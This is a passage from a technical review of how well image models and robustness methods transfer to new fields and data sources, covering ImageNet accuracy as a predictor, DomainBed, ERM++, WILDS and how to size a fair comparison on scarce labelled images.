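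For every applied dataset except EuroSAT, ImageNet accuracy combined with a model's average score on the other five applied datasets predicted its performance better than ImageNet accuracy alone. Results on several practical tasks can therefore help someone choose a network for a new field, even if none of those tasks comes from that field.

### ImageNet scores and ecology

A more recent comparison in ecology also found a weak relationship. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 pre-trained vision transformers on nine ecological tasks, such as identifying fungi, plankton and individual beluga whales. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average score (95% interval 20% to 58%). The rank correlation was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among models with ImageNet accuracy above 75%.

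The correlation appears weaker among the best models, but this is uncertain. The interval for their correlation of 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the overall figure, and restricting any comparison to similar models tends to lower the correlation. The paper also gives different figures in one passage, where the correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.55.

Stevens estimates that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy puts about 22% of all pairs in the wrong order, and about 30% of pairs among the best models. He calculates this as $\frac{1}{2}(1-\rho)$ from Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, but that formula is for Kendall's τ. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, his Spearman correlations of 0.55 for all models and 0.42 for the best models correspond to about 31% and 36% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random ordering.

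BioBench uses frozen features, so these results may partly reflect differences in pre-training recipes, as in the earlier experiments with public networks. Frozen features can also perform far worse than a specialised model. The best scored 9.2 on recognising individual belugas, while a published specialised method scored 66.5.

### Medical images from a second source

The evidence is more favourable when the pre-training data and the network both grow substantially. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021), Google researchers pre-trained networks of several sizes on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million ordinary images, then fine-tuned them on mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions.

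Each task also had a second test set that was not used for training. The source changed from British to American mammograms, from the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays to another hospital's X-rays, and from a remote dermatology service to skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows the gains of a large network pre-trained on 300 million images over a standard ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The last column gives the part of the gain on the second test set that came from pre-training the same large network on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million.

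| Task | Measure | Gain at the original source (points) | Gain at the new source (points) | Part from more pre-training data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | AUROC | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Mean AUROC | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Skin conditions | Accuracy | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

AUROC here measures how well a model separates images with the disease from images without it. The gains were larger at the new source on all three tasks, so large-scale pre-training also helped outside the hospital that supplied the training data. But on skin conditions, most of the gain came from the larger network and its other design changes.

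The contrast was greatest on chest X-rays, where the best and worst models differed by about one point on CheXpert and by more than four points on the other hospital's X-rays. A team that tested only on CheXpert might have chosen the smaller model to save money, without knowing how much worse it would do at the other hospital.

These results show positive relative robustness for the large models. Mustafa and colleagues didn't fit a line to standard models, so it is unclear how much effective robustness the large models had. ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images, gave results close to those from 300 million images, so more web data may bring little further benefit.

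Raghu and colleagues had earlier found that ImageNet pre-training barely helped on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, and that small networks trained from scratch did about as well. The difference in network size makes the two studies easier to reconcile, since the largest network in the earlier study was about as large as the smallest in the later one. They also found that pre-training helped their largest model when labelled images were scarce.

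### Pre-training data and new camera locations

Pre-training on ImageNet clearly improves effective robustness on iWildCam, the WILDS dataset that tests classifiers at new camera locations. After fine-tuning, pre-trained networks fall on a higher line than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, changed the pre-training data in several ways to find out what causes this:

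- **Number of images:** 25,000 ImageNet images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, already gave a clear benefit. With 5,000 images the benefit disappeared.
- **Detail of the labels:** Merging 1,000 classes into 232 lowered the line slightly. Even five very broad classes were better than no pre-training.
- **Subject:** Pre-training on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on its animals, although the task was to recognise animals. The animal images gave slightly higher scores overall.
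- **Variety:** With the number of images fixed, using more classes or more varied images within each class made no difference.
- **Source:** iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife and plant photographs, was no better than ImageNet. Artificial fractal patterns helped less. Realistic generated images worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but fell slightly behind at a million.

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that data quantity matters most, but their CLIP results suggest that its effect levels off. CLIP models pre-trained on 400 million images fell on the same line as models pre-trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images. Their accuracies covered a different range, but the extra data added no effective robustness.

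The result may also be specific to iWildCam. On FMoW's satellite images, fine-tuned networks don't show the same advantage over networks trained from scratch. On DomainNet, which covers several image styles, the advantage appears only for some pairs of styles. Nobody has yet identified a property that predicts where pre-training will give this advantage, so researchers in a new field have to test for it.

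### Accuracy in different parts of the world

Average accuracy can rise while some users benefit much less than others. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), researchers tested 98 models on DollarStreet and GeoDE, two collections of household objects photographed around the world. They measured each model's geographic disparity, the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

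$$\Delta = \max_{i,j}|P_i - P_j|$$

Here $P_i$ is the accuracy in region $i$. Models were generally best on European photographs and worst on African ones.

On DollarStreet, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa more than tripled from the weakest models to the best ones. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. Even the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points. Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose by only 0.53 points for each extra point on ImageNet, compared with 1.18 on ImageNetV2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet.

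A wider gap in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more biased towards Europe. If the odds of a right answer are always twice as high for European photographs, a model with 10% accuracy on them gets 5.3% on African photographs, a gap of 4.7 points. A better model with 40% on European photographs gets 25% on African ones, a gap of 15 points. Accuracies on DollarStreet were low enough for this to matter, with one vision transformer averaging 23.5%. Even so, people in Africa still get a much less accurate classifier and have gained less from progress.

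On GeoDE, higher ImageNet scores predicted neither a larger nor a smaller gap, so the widening found on DollarStreet does not hold for every dataset. The best CLIP model's gap on GeoDE was 6.5 points.

Richards and colleagues narrowed the gap on both datasets by retraining only the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet's training images. Average accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23.5% to 76.8% and the gap fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, though some of that improvement probably came from learning the dataset's own classes. GeoDE is a better test because the model did not train on it. Accuracy on GeoDE rose from 65.4% to 77.0% and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. More representative training images therefore helped in a way that a better ImageNet score alone had not.

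### General and field-specific pre-training

Researchers in a field with enough unlabelled images can pre-train their own network on those images instead of relying on web photographs. Recent comparisons of the two approaches have had different results in different fields.

In ecology, general models scored slightly higher on average than a specialised model, but lower on several tasks. The table gives BioBench scores for two general models, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, and for BioCLIP 2, a model specialised for living things. The average covers all nine tasks.

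| Task | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus species | 39.0 | 34.2 | 51.0 |
| Pressed plants | 65.2 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| Living plants | 47.9 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| Animals in camera traps | 29.3 | 30.5 | 24.7 |
| Behaviour in drone video | 58.4 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| Mammal behaviour in web video | 73.9 | 57.1 | 46.4 |
| Average | 43.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

BioCLIP 2 was best at identifying plants and fungi, while the general models were better at recognising behaviour and animals in camera traps. The averages alone would therefore be a poor guide for a botanist or someone studying zebra behaviour. Training data may not be the only reason for these differences, because SigLIP 2, one of the general models, had a larger network and used higher-resolution images.

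In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested frozen features from DINOv3 on medical images. DINOv3 is a general model from Meta, trained on 1.7 billion unlabelled images. On one set of chest X-rays, its AUROC was 78.7%, compared with 77.7% for BiomedCLIP, which was trained on images from medical articles. On another set, BiomedCLIP led by 88.3% to 87.1%. DINOv3 beat a specialised model on CT scans, but that model was pre-trained on only about 50,000 samples.

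Models pre-trained for pathology, such as UNI and CONCH, were far ahead on microscope slides of tissue. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on Camelyon16 slides to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then tested them on Camelyon17 slides from hospitals not in the training set.

| Network | Pre-training images | Accuracy, original source (%) | Accuracy, new hospitals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
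| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| DINOv3, small | General | 84.7 | 76.1 |
| DINOv3, medium | General | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| UNI | Pathology | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CONCH | Pathology | 94.4 | 93.9 |

The DINOv3 models lost about nine points at the new hospitals, while the pathology models lost less than two. The original test set has only 129 slides, so an accuracy of 84.7% has a margin of error of about ±6 points, but the pathology models led by much more than that at the new hospitals. Of the general-purpose DINOv3 models, the small one beat the medium one in both tests. These comparisons used frozen features, and fine-tuning might narrow the difference.

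A specialised model also did better in some tests on retinal photographs. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) compares DINOv2 with RETFound, a model for retinal images. When trained on MESSIDOR-2, a dataset of diabetic eye disease, and tested on APTOS 2019, RETFound had a kappa of 0.40, while the three sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.17 and 0.29. Even 0.40 is low, so RETFound also performed poorly on the new dataset. In some other tests on new datasets, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly.

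Developers of general and specialised models report conflicting results about which kind does better on satellite images. *DINOv3* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence about the choice of pre-training images, because it compares two versions of the same large network, one pre-trained on web images and the other on satellite images. With frozen features, the web version averaged 81.6% on six remote-sensing tasks and the satellite version 81.1%. The web version led by 0.5 to 2.2 points on five tasks but trailed by 4.4 on the sixth.

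In *Earth AI* (2025), however, Google's remote-sensing model beat DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Averaged over several kinds of task, it improved on a standard ImageNet model by 14.93%, the largest improvement in that comparison. Google's researchers fine-tuned every network and chose a separate learning rate for each, whereas the DINOv3 comparison used frozen networks. They also compared their model with general models older than DINOv3, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

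Some of the tests are also too easy to show which models are better. On three of the six tasks in the DINOv3 comparison, both versions scored above 94%. *geo-eval-harness* (2026) compared 100 models but left two common satellite datasets, one of solar panels and one of brick kilns, out of its results. Most of the models scored above 95% on both, so the scores did little to separate them.

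## Whether robustness methods keep their gains on other data

Besides choosing a better pre-trained network, a team can add a robustness method when it fine-tunes the network on its own images. Papers that introduce such methods usually report a gain over standard training (ERM). But when other researchers repeated the comparison on more datasets and tuned ERM as carefully as the new methods, the gains from methods that penalise differences between domains mostly disappeared. Some simpler methods, such as averaging a network's weights from different points in training, have kept more of their gains.

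### DomainBed

Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains and testing it on a domain it wasn't trained on. By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and used it to compare empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight other algorithms.

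Two of DomainBed's seven datasets consist of altered handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST's domains differ in rotation angle, and Colored MNIST's differ in how colour relates to the label. The other five contain ordinary images, and Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) list the datasets' sizes in *DSP-Reg*.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches |
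| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four older photograph collections |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Wildlife cameras at four locations |
| DomainNet | about 586,000 | 345 | Six image styles |

Most of the eight methods compared with ERM use an invariance penalty. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs across domains. Group DRO is a form of group reweighting in which each domain is a group.

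Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm the same tuning budget of 20 random combinations of settings for each choice of test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM did better than the best published results they compared it with, reaching 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. They attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. Other methods had the same advantages in DomainBed, and none did much better than ERM. With the usual way of choosing a model, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, while the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst, Group DRO, averaged 65.5%.

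Giving each algorithm the same number of trials may still favour ERM slightly. IRM also has a penalty strength to tune, so 20 random trials cover its possible settings less thoroughly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claim only that large improvements over ERM proved hard to get on these datasets, not that no algorithm can beat it. They also question the datasets, since the easiest way for someone who needed to classify cartoons would be to label a few.

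### How choosing on the test domain creates a false gain

Twenty trials produce twenty models, and someone has to pick one. DomainBed compares three rules for doing so:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** trains extra models that each omit one training domain, tests them on the domain they omitted, and picks the settings with the best average. A final model with those settings then trains on all the training domains.
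- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but don't consider it a valid benchmark, because the task assumes that nobody has those labels.

The choice of rule changes the scores by more than the choice of algorithm usually does:

| Accuracy (%) | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
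|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ERM | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| Terra Incognita, IRM | 47.9 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| Average of seven, ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Average of seven, IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

If a paper selected its IRM model on the test domain but took its ERM figure from earlier work that used training-domain validation, IRM would appear to beat ERM by 3.7 points on Terra Incognita (50.9% against 47.2%). When the ERM model is also selected on the test domain, it scores 52.7%, which is 1.8 points better than IRM.

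On Colored MNIST, the same mismatch would give IRM a gain of 18.2 points. Selecting both algorithms' models on the test domain leaves a gain of 11.7 points, so IRM produces some models that rely less on colour. But validation on the training domains doesn't identify those models, and the advantage vanishes. IRM has the higher average in the last column because of Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, it averages almost two points less than ERM.

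A false gain can appear even if a method does nothing. Suppose that the test-domain accuracies of models with different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The best of $n$ models is then expected to be $c_n\sigma$ above the average, where $c_n$ is about 1.16 for 5 models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. If $\sigma$ is 2 points, picking the best of 20 on the test domain adds 3.7 points. Picking from 100 models instead of 5 adds 2.7 points, so the method and its baseline need the same number of models as well as the same selection rule.

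Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. To check a claimed gain, a reader can look first for that rule and then for whether the baseline used it too.

### A better-tuned baseline

DomainBed's version of ERM was itself far from the best that standard training can do. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, tuned parts of the training procedure that DomainBed had left fixed:

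1. They trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, instead of for a fixed number of steps, and then trained again on all the images, including those they had set aside for validation.
2. They started from better pre-trained weights. For a ResNet-50, the best were weights that had come from training with AugMix.
3. They trained the new last layer alone for a few hundred steps before fine-tuning the whole network, so that its large early errors would not disturb the pre-trained features.
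4. They averaged the network's weights over the course of training.

The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the five datasets of ordinary images. DiWA averages network weights, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to those of the pre-trained network.

| Method added | To DomainBed's ERM (%) | To ERM++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| DiWA | 68.0 | 69.3 |

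DiWA's gain shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.4, and MIRO's from 1.7 to 0.5. ERM++ gains 4.7 points over ordinary ERM, but 1.2 of those come from also training on the validation images.

ERM++ already contains two robustness methods, because it averages weights and its starting weights come from AugMix. DiWA also averages weights, so it has less to add to ERM++. The comparison shows that the methods overlap and that a few simple ones provide most of the benefit. It doesn't show that robustness methods are useless and only tuning matters.

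Weight averaging has the most consistent record. SWAD, a weight-averaging method, beat DomainBed's ERM on all five datasets by between 1.8 and 3.9 points, including 2.2 points on Terra Incognita, whose wildlife camera images are the least like web photographs. More elaborate methods can still help on Terra Incognita, where MIRO combined with SWAD reached 52.9%, compared with 51.2% for ERM++, although ERM++ had the higher average across datasets.

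The weakest baseline in *ERM++* is a vision transformer trained with ordinary ERM, which averaged 61.1%, below the smaller ResNet-50. Adding MIRO raised the average by 12.6 points to 73.7%, but ERM++ reached 78.6% on the same architecture (from different starting weights). Much of MIRO's gain probably came from preventing the loss of pre-trained features that Hwang and colleagues saw in badly configured fine-tuning.

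Teterwak and colleagues point out that the pre-training images may resemble the test images more than the fine-tuning images do. For example, a network may be pre-trained on photographs, fine-tuned on sketches, and then tested on photographs. A method can succeed on such a test by preserving what the network learned in pre-training. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes a way to distinguish this from learning something new. It splits DomainBed's images by how well a pre-trained image-text model matches each picture to its label, so researchers can score methods separately on well-matched and poorly matched images. Images with very low match scores mostly have wrong labels, so the split also needs a lower cutoff to exclude them.

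### Two claims from 2026

Researchers still usually test new algorithms on DomainBed's datasets, and recent papers often leave out the strongest baselines. Han and colleagues' DSP-Reg measures how sensitive the network is to each of its weights in each training domain, and penalises reliance on weights whose sensitivity varies a lot between domains. It averages 66.7% accuracy on the five datasets, against 63.3% for ERM and 66.3% for the best rivals in the comparison. The comparison omits SWAD, which had averaged 66.9%, and ERM++, which averages 68.9%.

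*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) introduced RC-ALIGN, which makes the features of each class more similar across domains. The paper reports 73.0% accuracy on four of the datasets, against 68.9% for ERM. Its comparison includes SWAD but not ERM++. The table compares the methods, with the older results taken from Teterwak and colleagues.

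| Accuracy (%) | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-Reg (2026) | 87.5 | 80.1 | 69.4 | 50.7 | 71.9 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| RC-ALIGN (2026) | 87.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 73.0 |
| DiWA | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 73.1 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 88.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 73.3 |
| ERM++ | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 73.4 |

Neither new method has the best average, but RC-ALIGN has the best score on VLCS, three points above ERM++, and also beats ERM++ on Terra Incognita. The comparison with ERM++ is a little unfair to the new methods because they started from ordinary ImageNet weights and ERM++ did not.

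On the same five datasets, Han and colleagues report an average of 63.3% for ERM, while Teterwak and colleagues report 64.2%. This 0.9-point gap is more than twice DSP-Reg's lead over its best listed rivals. Copying a baseline from another paper can therefore create or hide a gain of that size.

Yeom and colleagues also tested RC-ALIGN on versions of the datasets with very unequal class sizes. On Terra Incognita, it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for ERM. CRT, an older method for unequal class sizes, achieved about three quarters of that gain (81.6% accuracy) without using domains or trying to correct for differences between cameras.

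### Methods on WILDS

PACS and OfficeHome test robustness to changes of style that few applications involve. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on data from new hospitals, cameras and years. The table gives results for four of the image datasets, with standard deviations across at least three runs. Its first row gives ERM's score in a comparable in-distribution test. The task in RxRx1 is to identify which genetic change scientists made to the cells in a microscope image, and the test images come from new batches of experiments.

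| Method | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy) | RxRx1 (accuracy) | FMoW (worst region) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no shift | 47.0 | 93.2 | 39.8 | 48.6 |
| ERM | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 1.3 |
| CORAL | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 31.7 ± 1.2 |
| IRM | 15.1 ± 4.9 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |

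Only one of the twelve comparisons favours a robustness method. CORAL leads by 1.8 points on iWildCam, but with so few runs, a gap that small could be chance. IRM halved the score on iWildCam and cut it by almost three quarters on RxRx1.

Group DRO did raise accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0% on CivilComments, where the goal is to classify online comments about every demographic group accurately. Giving rare groups more weight can help there because, unlike a new hospital, they appear in the training data. CORAL and IRM also scored about ten points higher than ERM on CivilComments, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation sampling the rare groups more often, not to the penalties.

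Koh and colleagues cite a study in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

### Chest X-rays and intensive-care records

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) tested ERM and seven other algorithms on chest X-rays from four sites and on intensive-care records from several regions. On the X-rays, none of the seven consistently beat ERM by a significant margin, the same result as on DomainBed and WILDS.

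They then altered the data to find conditions under which the methods would help. In one version, they added a copy of the correct label as a feature and flipped it with a probability that differed between sites. At the strongest setting, this feature was right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time at the three training sites and 10% of the time at the test site. A model that relied on it would do very well in training and fail badly at the test site.

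An invariance penalty can use the variation between training sites to favor stable features, because those would be equally reliable at every site. In some of the altered versions of the intensive-care records, algorithms of this kind beat ERM, but only marginally, and only when the spurious correlation was strong. Zhang and colleagues also created training data in which the disease was more common in one sex than the other. None of the algorithms produced a fairer model than ERM without losing overall performance.

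These results fit the earlier two-feature example, in which relying on the background lowered accuracy only after the correlation had weakened by more than half. They suggest that the methods can work as intended, but that the conditions they need are uncommon in the real hospital data, or at least that ERM performs well enough under those that do occur.

### Whether the tests could have shown a benefit

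A supporter of these methods could object that no method could have improved the scores on these benchmarks, so we can't judge a method by its failure to improve them.

Models clearly had room to improve on WILDS. To measure how much, Koh and colleagues had to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new images. Densely planted wheat, for example, is harder for any model, even one trained on images of it. For FMoW and RxRx1, they trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the test source, and scored both models on that source. On FMoW, the second model reached 48.6% and the first 32.3%, so the difficulty of the images did not fully explain the first model's low score. The 48.6% is still a generous upper limit for robustness methods, because a model trained on images from the test source can learn things about it that no method could infer from other sources.

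A more serious objection is that relying on shortcuts doesn't reduce accuracy under some of these shifts. The shift in FMoW is one example, so IRM may remove shortcuts even though it doesn't beat ERM there. The result still suggests that IRM isn't worth the extra effort for classifying land use in later years.

IRM did very badly on iWildCam, even though the dataset has 323 cameras in all, far more domains than any DomainBed dataset. Having few training domains, such as three art styles, could also limit what a model learns from an invariance penalty, but it doesn't explain this result.

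On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital varies so much between runs that small gains are hard to detect. The standard deviation is 6.4 points for ERM and 7.7 for CORAL, so detecting a true gain of three points would take more than 40 runs of each method. The published results can rule out a very large benefit, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

### 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied the choices made in ordinary fine-tuning in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), whereas most of these studies compare special training algorithms. They used 36 datasets from ten tasks, including PACS, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and parts of WILDS, and nine architectures pre-trained on ImageNet. Within each task, they fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on the others, which gave 172 ID–OOD dataset pairs. They trained over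 31,000 networks with different augmentations, learning rates and amounts of data, and compared fine-tuning the whole network with training only its last layer.

The 172 pairs are not independent, because a task with $n$ domains gives $n(n-1)$ of them. DomainNet's six styles account for 30 pairs. Wenzel and colleagues limit this problem by averaging their correlations over tasks.

When they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for each pair, they found four patterns:

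- **A rising line**, as in accuracy on the line. This appeared only for some of the pairs.
- **A vertical line**, where models with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, had very different OOD accuracies.
- **A horizontal line near zero**, where nothing the models learned carried over.
- **A shapeless cloud**, with almost no correlation.

The ranking of architectures looked mostly random from one dataset pair to another. This suggests that the vertical lines don't appear only because the ID test was too easy to separate good models from bad ones, since in that case the same architectures should rank highest on every OOD dataset.

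Wenzel and colleagues found no cases where models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and they advise improving ID accuracy as the main way to improve OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues later found such cases by looking within single networks and at more varied models, so the advice is a reasonable default but doesn't always hold.

### A second shifted dataset as a guide

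In the same study, Wenzel and colleagues tested which measurements predict how well a model will do on an OOD dataset. ID accuracy was the best predictor among those that need no other real dataset. To see whether anything else added to it, they fitted a line to each pair of datasets and computed how far each model lay above it. This distance resembles effective robustness, except that the line is fitted to all the models. They calculated the rank correlation of that distance with each measurement. Accuracy on artificially corrupted ID images correlated strongly with OOD accuracy, but it added little once they adjusted for ID accuracy. Resistance to adversarial attacks added almost nothing.

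Accuracy on another shifted dataset from the same task was the best predictor, and it kept much of its predictive power after the adjustment. For example, a team that wants to classify sketches can learn more from a model's accuracy on clip art and paintings than from its accuracy on blurred photographs.

This seems to contradict DomainBed, where leave-one-domain-out selection did worse than validation on the training domains. But leave-one-domain-out selection removes a domain from the training data, which is a third of the domains when there are only three. Wenzel and colleagues used datasets that were not part of the training set anyway, so they lost no training data. Koh and colleagues did the same on WILDS, with separate cameras and hospitals for validation, and it worked as well as or better than validation on ID images. An extra shifted dataset is therefore useful for choosing a model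 if the team can spare it from training.

A shifted dataset is particularly valuable for checking calibration. Of all the measurements in the study, calibration carried over worst from ID to OOD data, so a model whose confidence is reliable at one hospital may well be overconfident at the next. Calibration on corrupted images predicted OOD calibration better than calibration on clean images did, and calibration on a real shifted dataset predicted it better still.

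### Augmentation when labelled images are scarce

Wenzel and colleagues directly tested only one robustness method, augmentation. They compared the average result of fine-tuning with AugMix and with RandAugment to that of fine-tuning without extra augmentation. Augmentation generally raised accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and shifted images, most of all on shifted ones. The gain was usually larger when the networks had only 10 or 100 training images per class.

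This is better evidence of transfer than exists for most robustness methods, because it covers ten tasks rather than only the benchmark where the method first succeeded. But ordinary accuracy also rose, so part of the gain is a general improvement. Averaging the two methods hides any difference between them.

The best way to fine-tune also depended on the amount of data. With full datasets, fine-tuning the whole network was better on most tasks, but with 10 images per class, training only the last layer was better on 40% of them.

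Average OOD error ranged from 36.4% to 44.3% across the nine architectures, a much wider gap than the one between the averages of ERM and competing methods on DomainBed. The architectures also differ in their pre-training, so the architecture itself may not be the cause of the differences in error.

### Robustness on ImageNet and on later tasks

Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether networks that do well on shifted versions of ImageNet are more robust after fine-tuning on other tasks. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet predicted OOD accuracy on the new tasks, even after they adjusted for ID accuracy on those tasks. Accuracy on the shifted versions added little to the prediction. Someone choosing among standard pre-trained networks can therefore mostly ignore their accuracy on the shifted versions.

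This doesn't settle whether a robustness method that works on ImageNet will work elsewhere, because these networks had hardly any effective robustness to carry over. Their accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet was almost perfectly correlated with their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

There is little direct evidence on whether robustness methods keep their gains on other data, and it is mixed. Teterwak and colleagues found AugMix weights to be the best starting point for a ResNet-50 on DomainBed's datasets, but the usual weights came from an older, simpler training recipe, which may explain part of the difference. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that pre-training with AugMix didn't improve results on camera-trap images or eye photographs, but they didn't test on images from new locations or hospitals. A clean test would be to pre-train one architecture with and without the method,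 fine-tune both versions the same way, and compare them on a shifted test set for the new task.

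## Testing a method in a field with few labelled images

A gain on ImageNet is weak evidence that a method will help in another field, so a team that wants to use the method there has to test it on its own images. Take a wildlife survey with 200 labelled photographs from each of 12 cameras, 2,400 in all. The team plans to install more cameras and wants to know whether fine-tuning with AugMix would identify animals at the new sites more accurately than standard training. It could run the trial like this:

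1. Write down the expected shift. At a new camera the background, the light and the mix of animals will change, but the list of species will not. The team should also decide how large a gain would justify the extra work.
2. Reserve whole domains for the final test, here every photograph from five of the cameras. If the team split the photographs at random instead, the test set would contain backgrounds from the training set.
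3. Tune the baseline and the method equally, without using the reserved cameras. Both start from the same pre-trained weights and get the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing a model. Two more cameras can serve as shifted validation data, which are often a better guide than ID images.
4. Test both models on the same images and record which images each one gets right. Repeat this with several random seeds.
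5. Report the result for every reserved camera, along with both models' accuracy on held-out photographs from the training cameras, to separate added robustness from a general gain in accuracy.

Information about the test images can also leak into training in less obvious ways. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of computing normalisation statistics from the whole dataset before splitting it. To avoid leakage, photographs from one burst, or X-rays of one patient, have to be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

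When a field has labelled images from only four hospitals, researchers can't set several hospitals aside for testing. They can instead train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each hospital has been the test set once. They have to redo the tuning each time without the test hospital's images, because settings chosen with those images would make the test too easy. The four results aren't fully independent, since the training sets overlap.

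### How many labelled images a comparison needs

If a model correctly classifies 80% of 200 images from one camera reserved for testing, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about ±5.5 percentage points, compared with less than ±1 point on 10,000 images. Testing on that one camera therefore gives very little evidence about whether a method improves accuracy by two points.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gain of a given size if the gain is real. The usual target is 80%, with a significance level of 5%. If the two models classify separate sets of images, the number of images needed for each model is about

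$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $p$ is the average of the two accuracies and $\Delta$ is the gain. Detecting a two-point gain at around 80% accuracy takes 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 6,300, images per model.

Testing both models on the same images takes far fewer. The number depends on $d$, the share of images on which exactly one model is right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest gain that such a test can detect with 80% power:

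$$\Delta_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If $d$ is 10%, detecting a two-point gain requires 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 shared images. The table gives the smallest detectable gain, in points, for other cases.

| Shared test images | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

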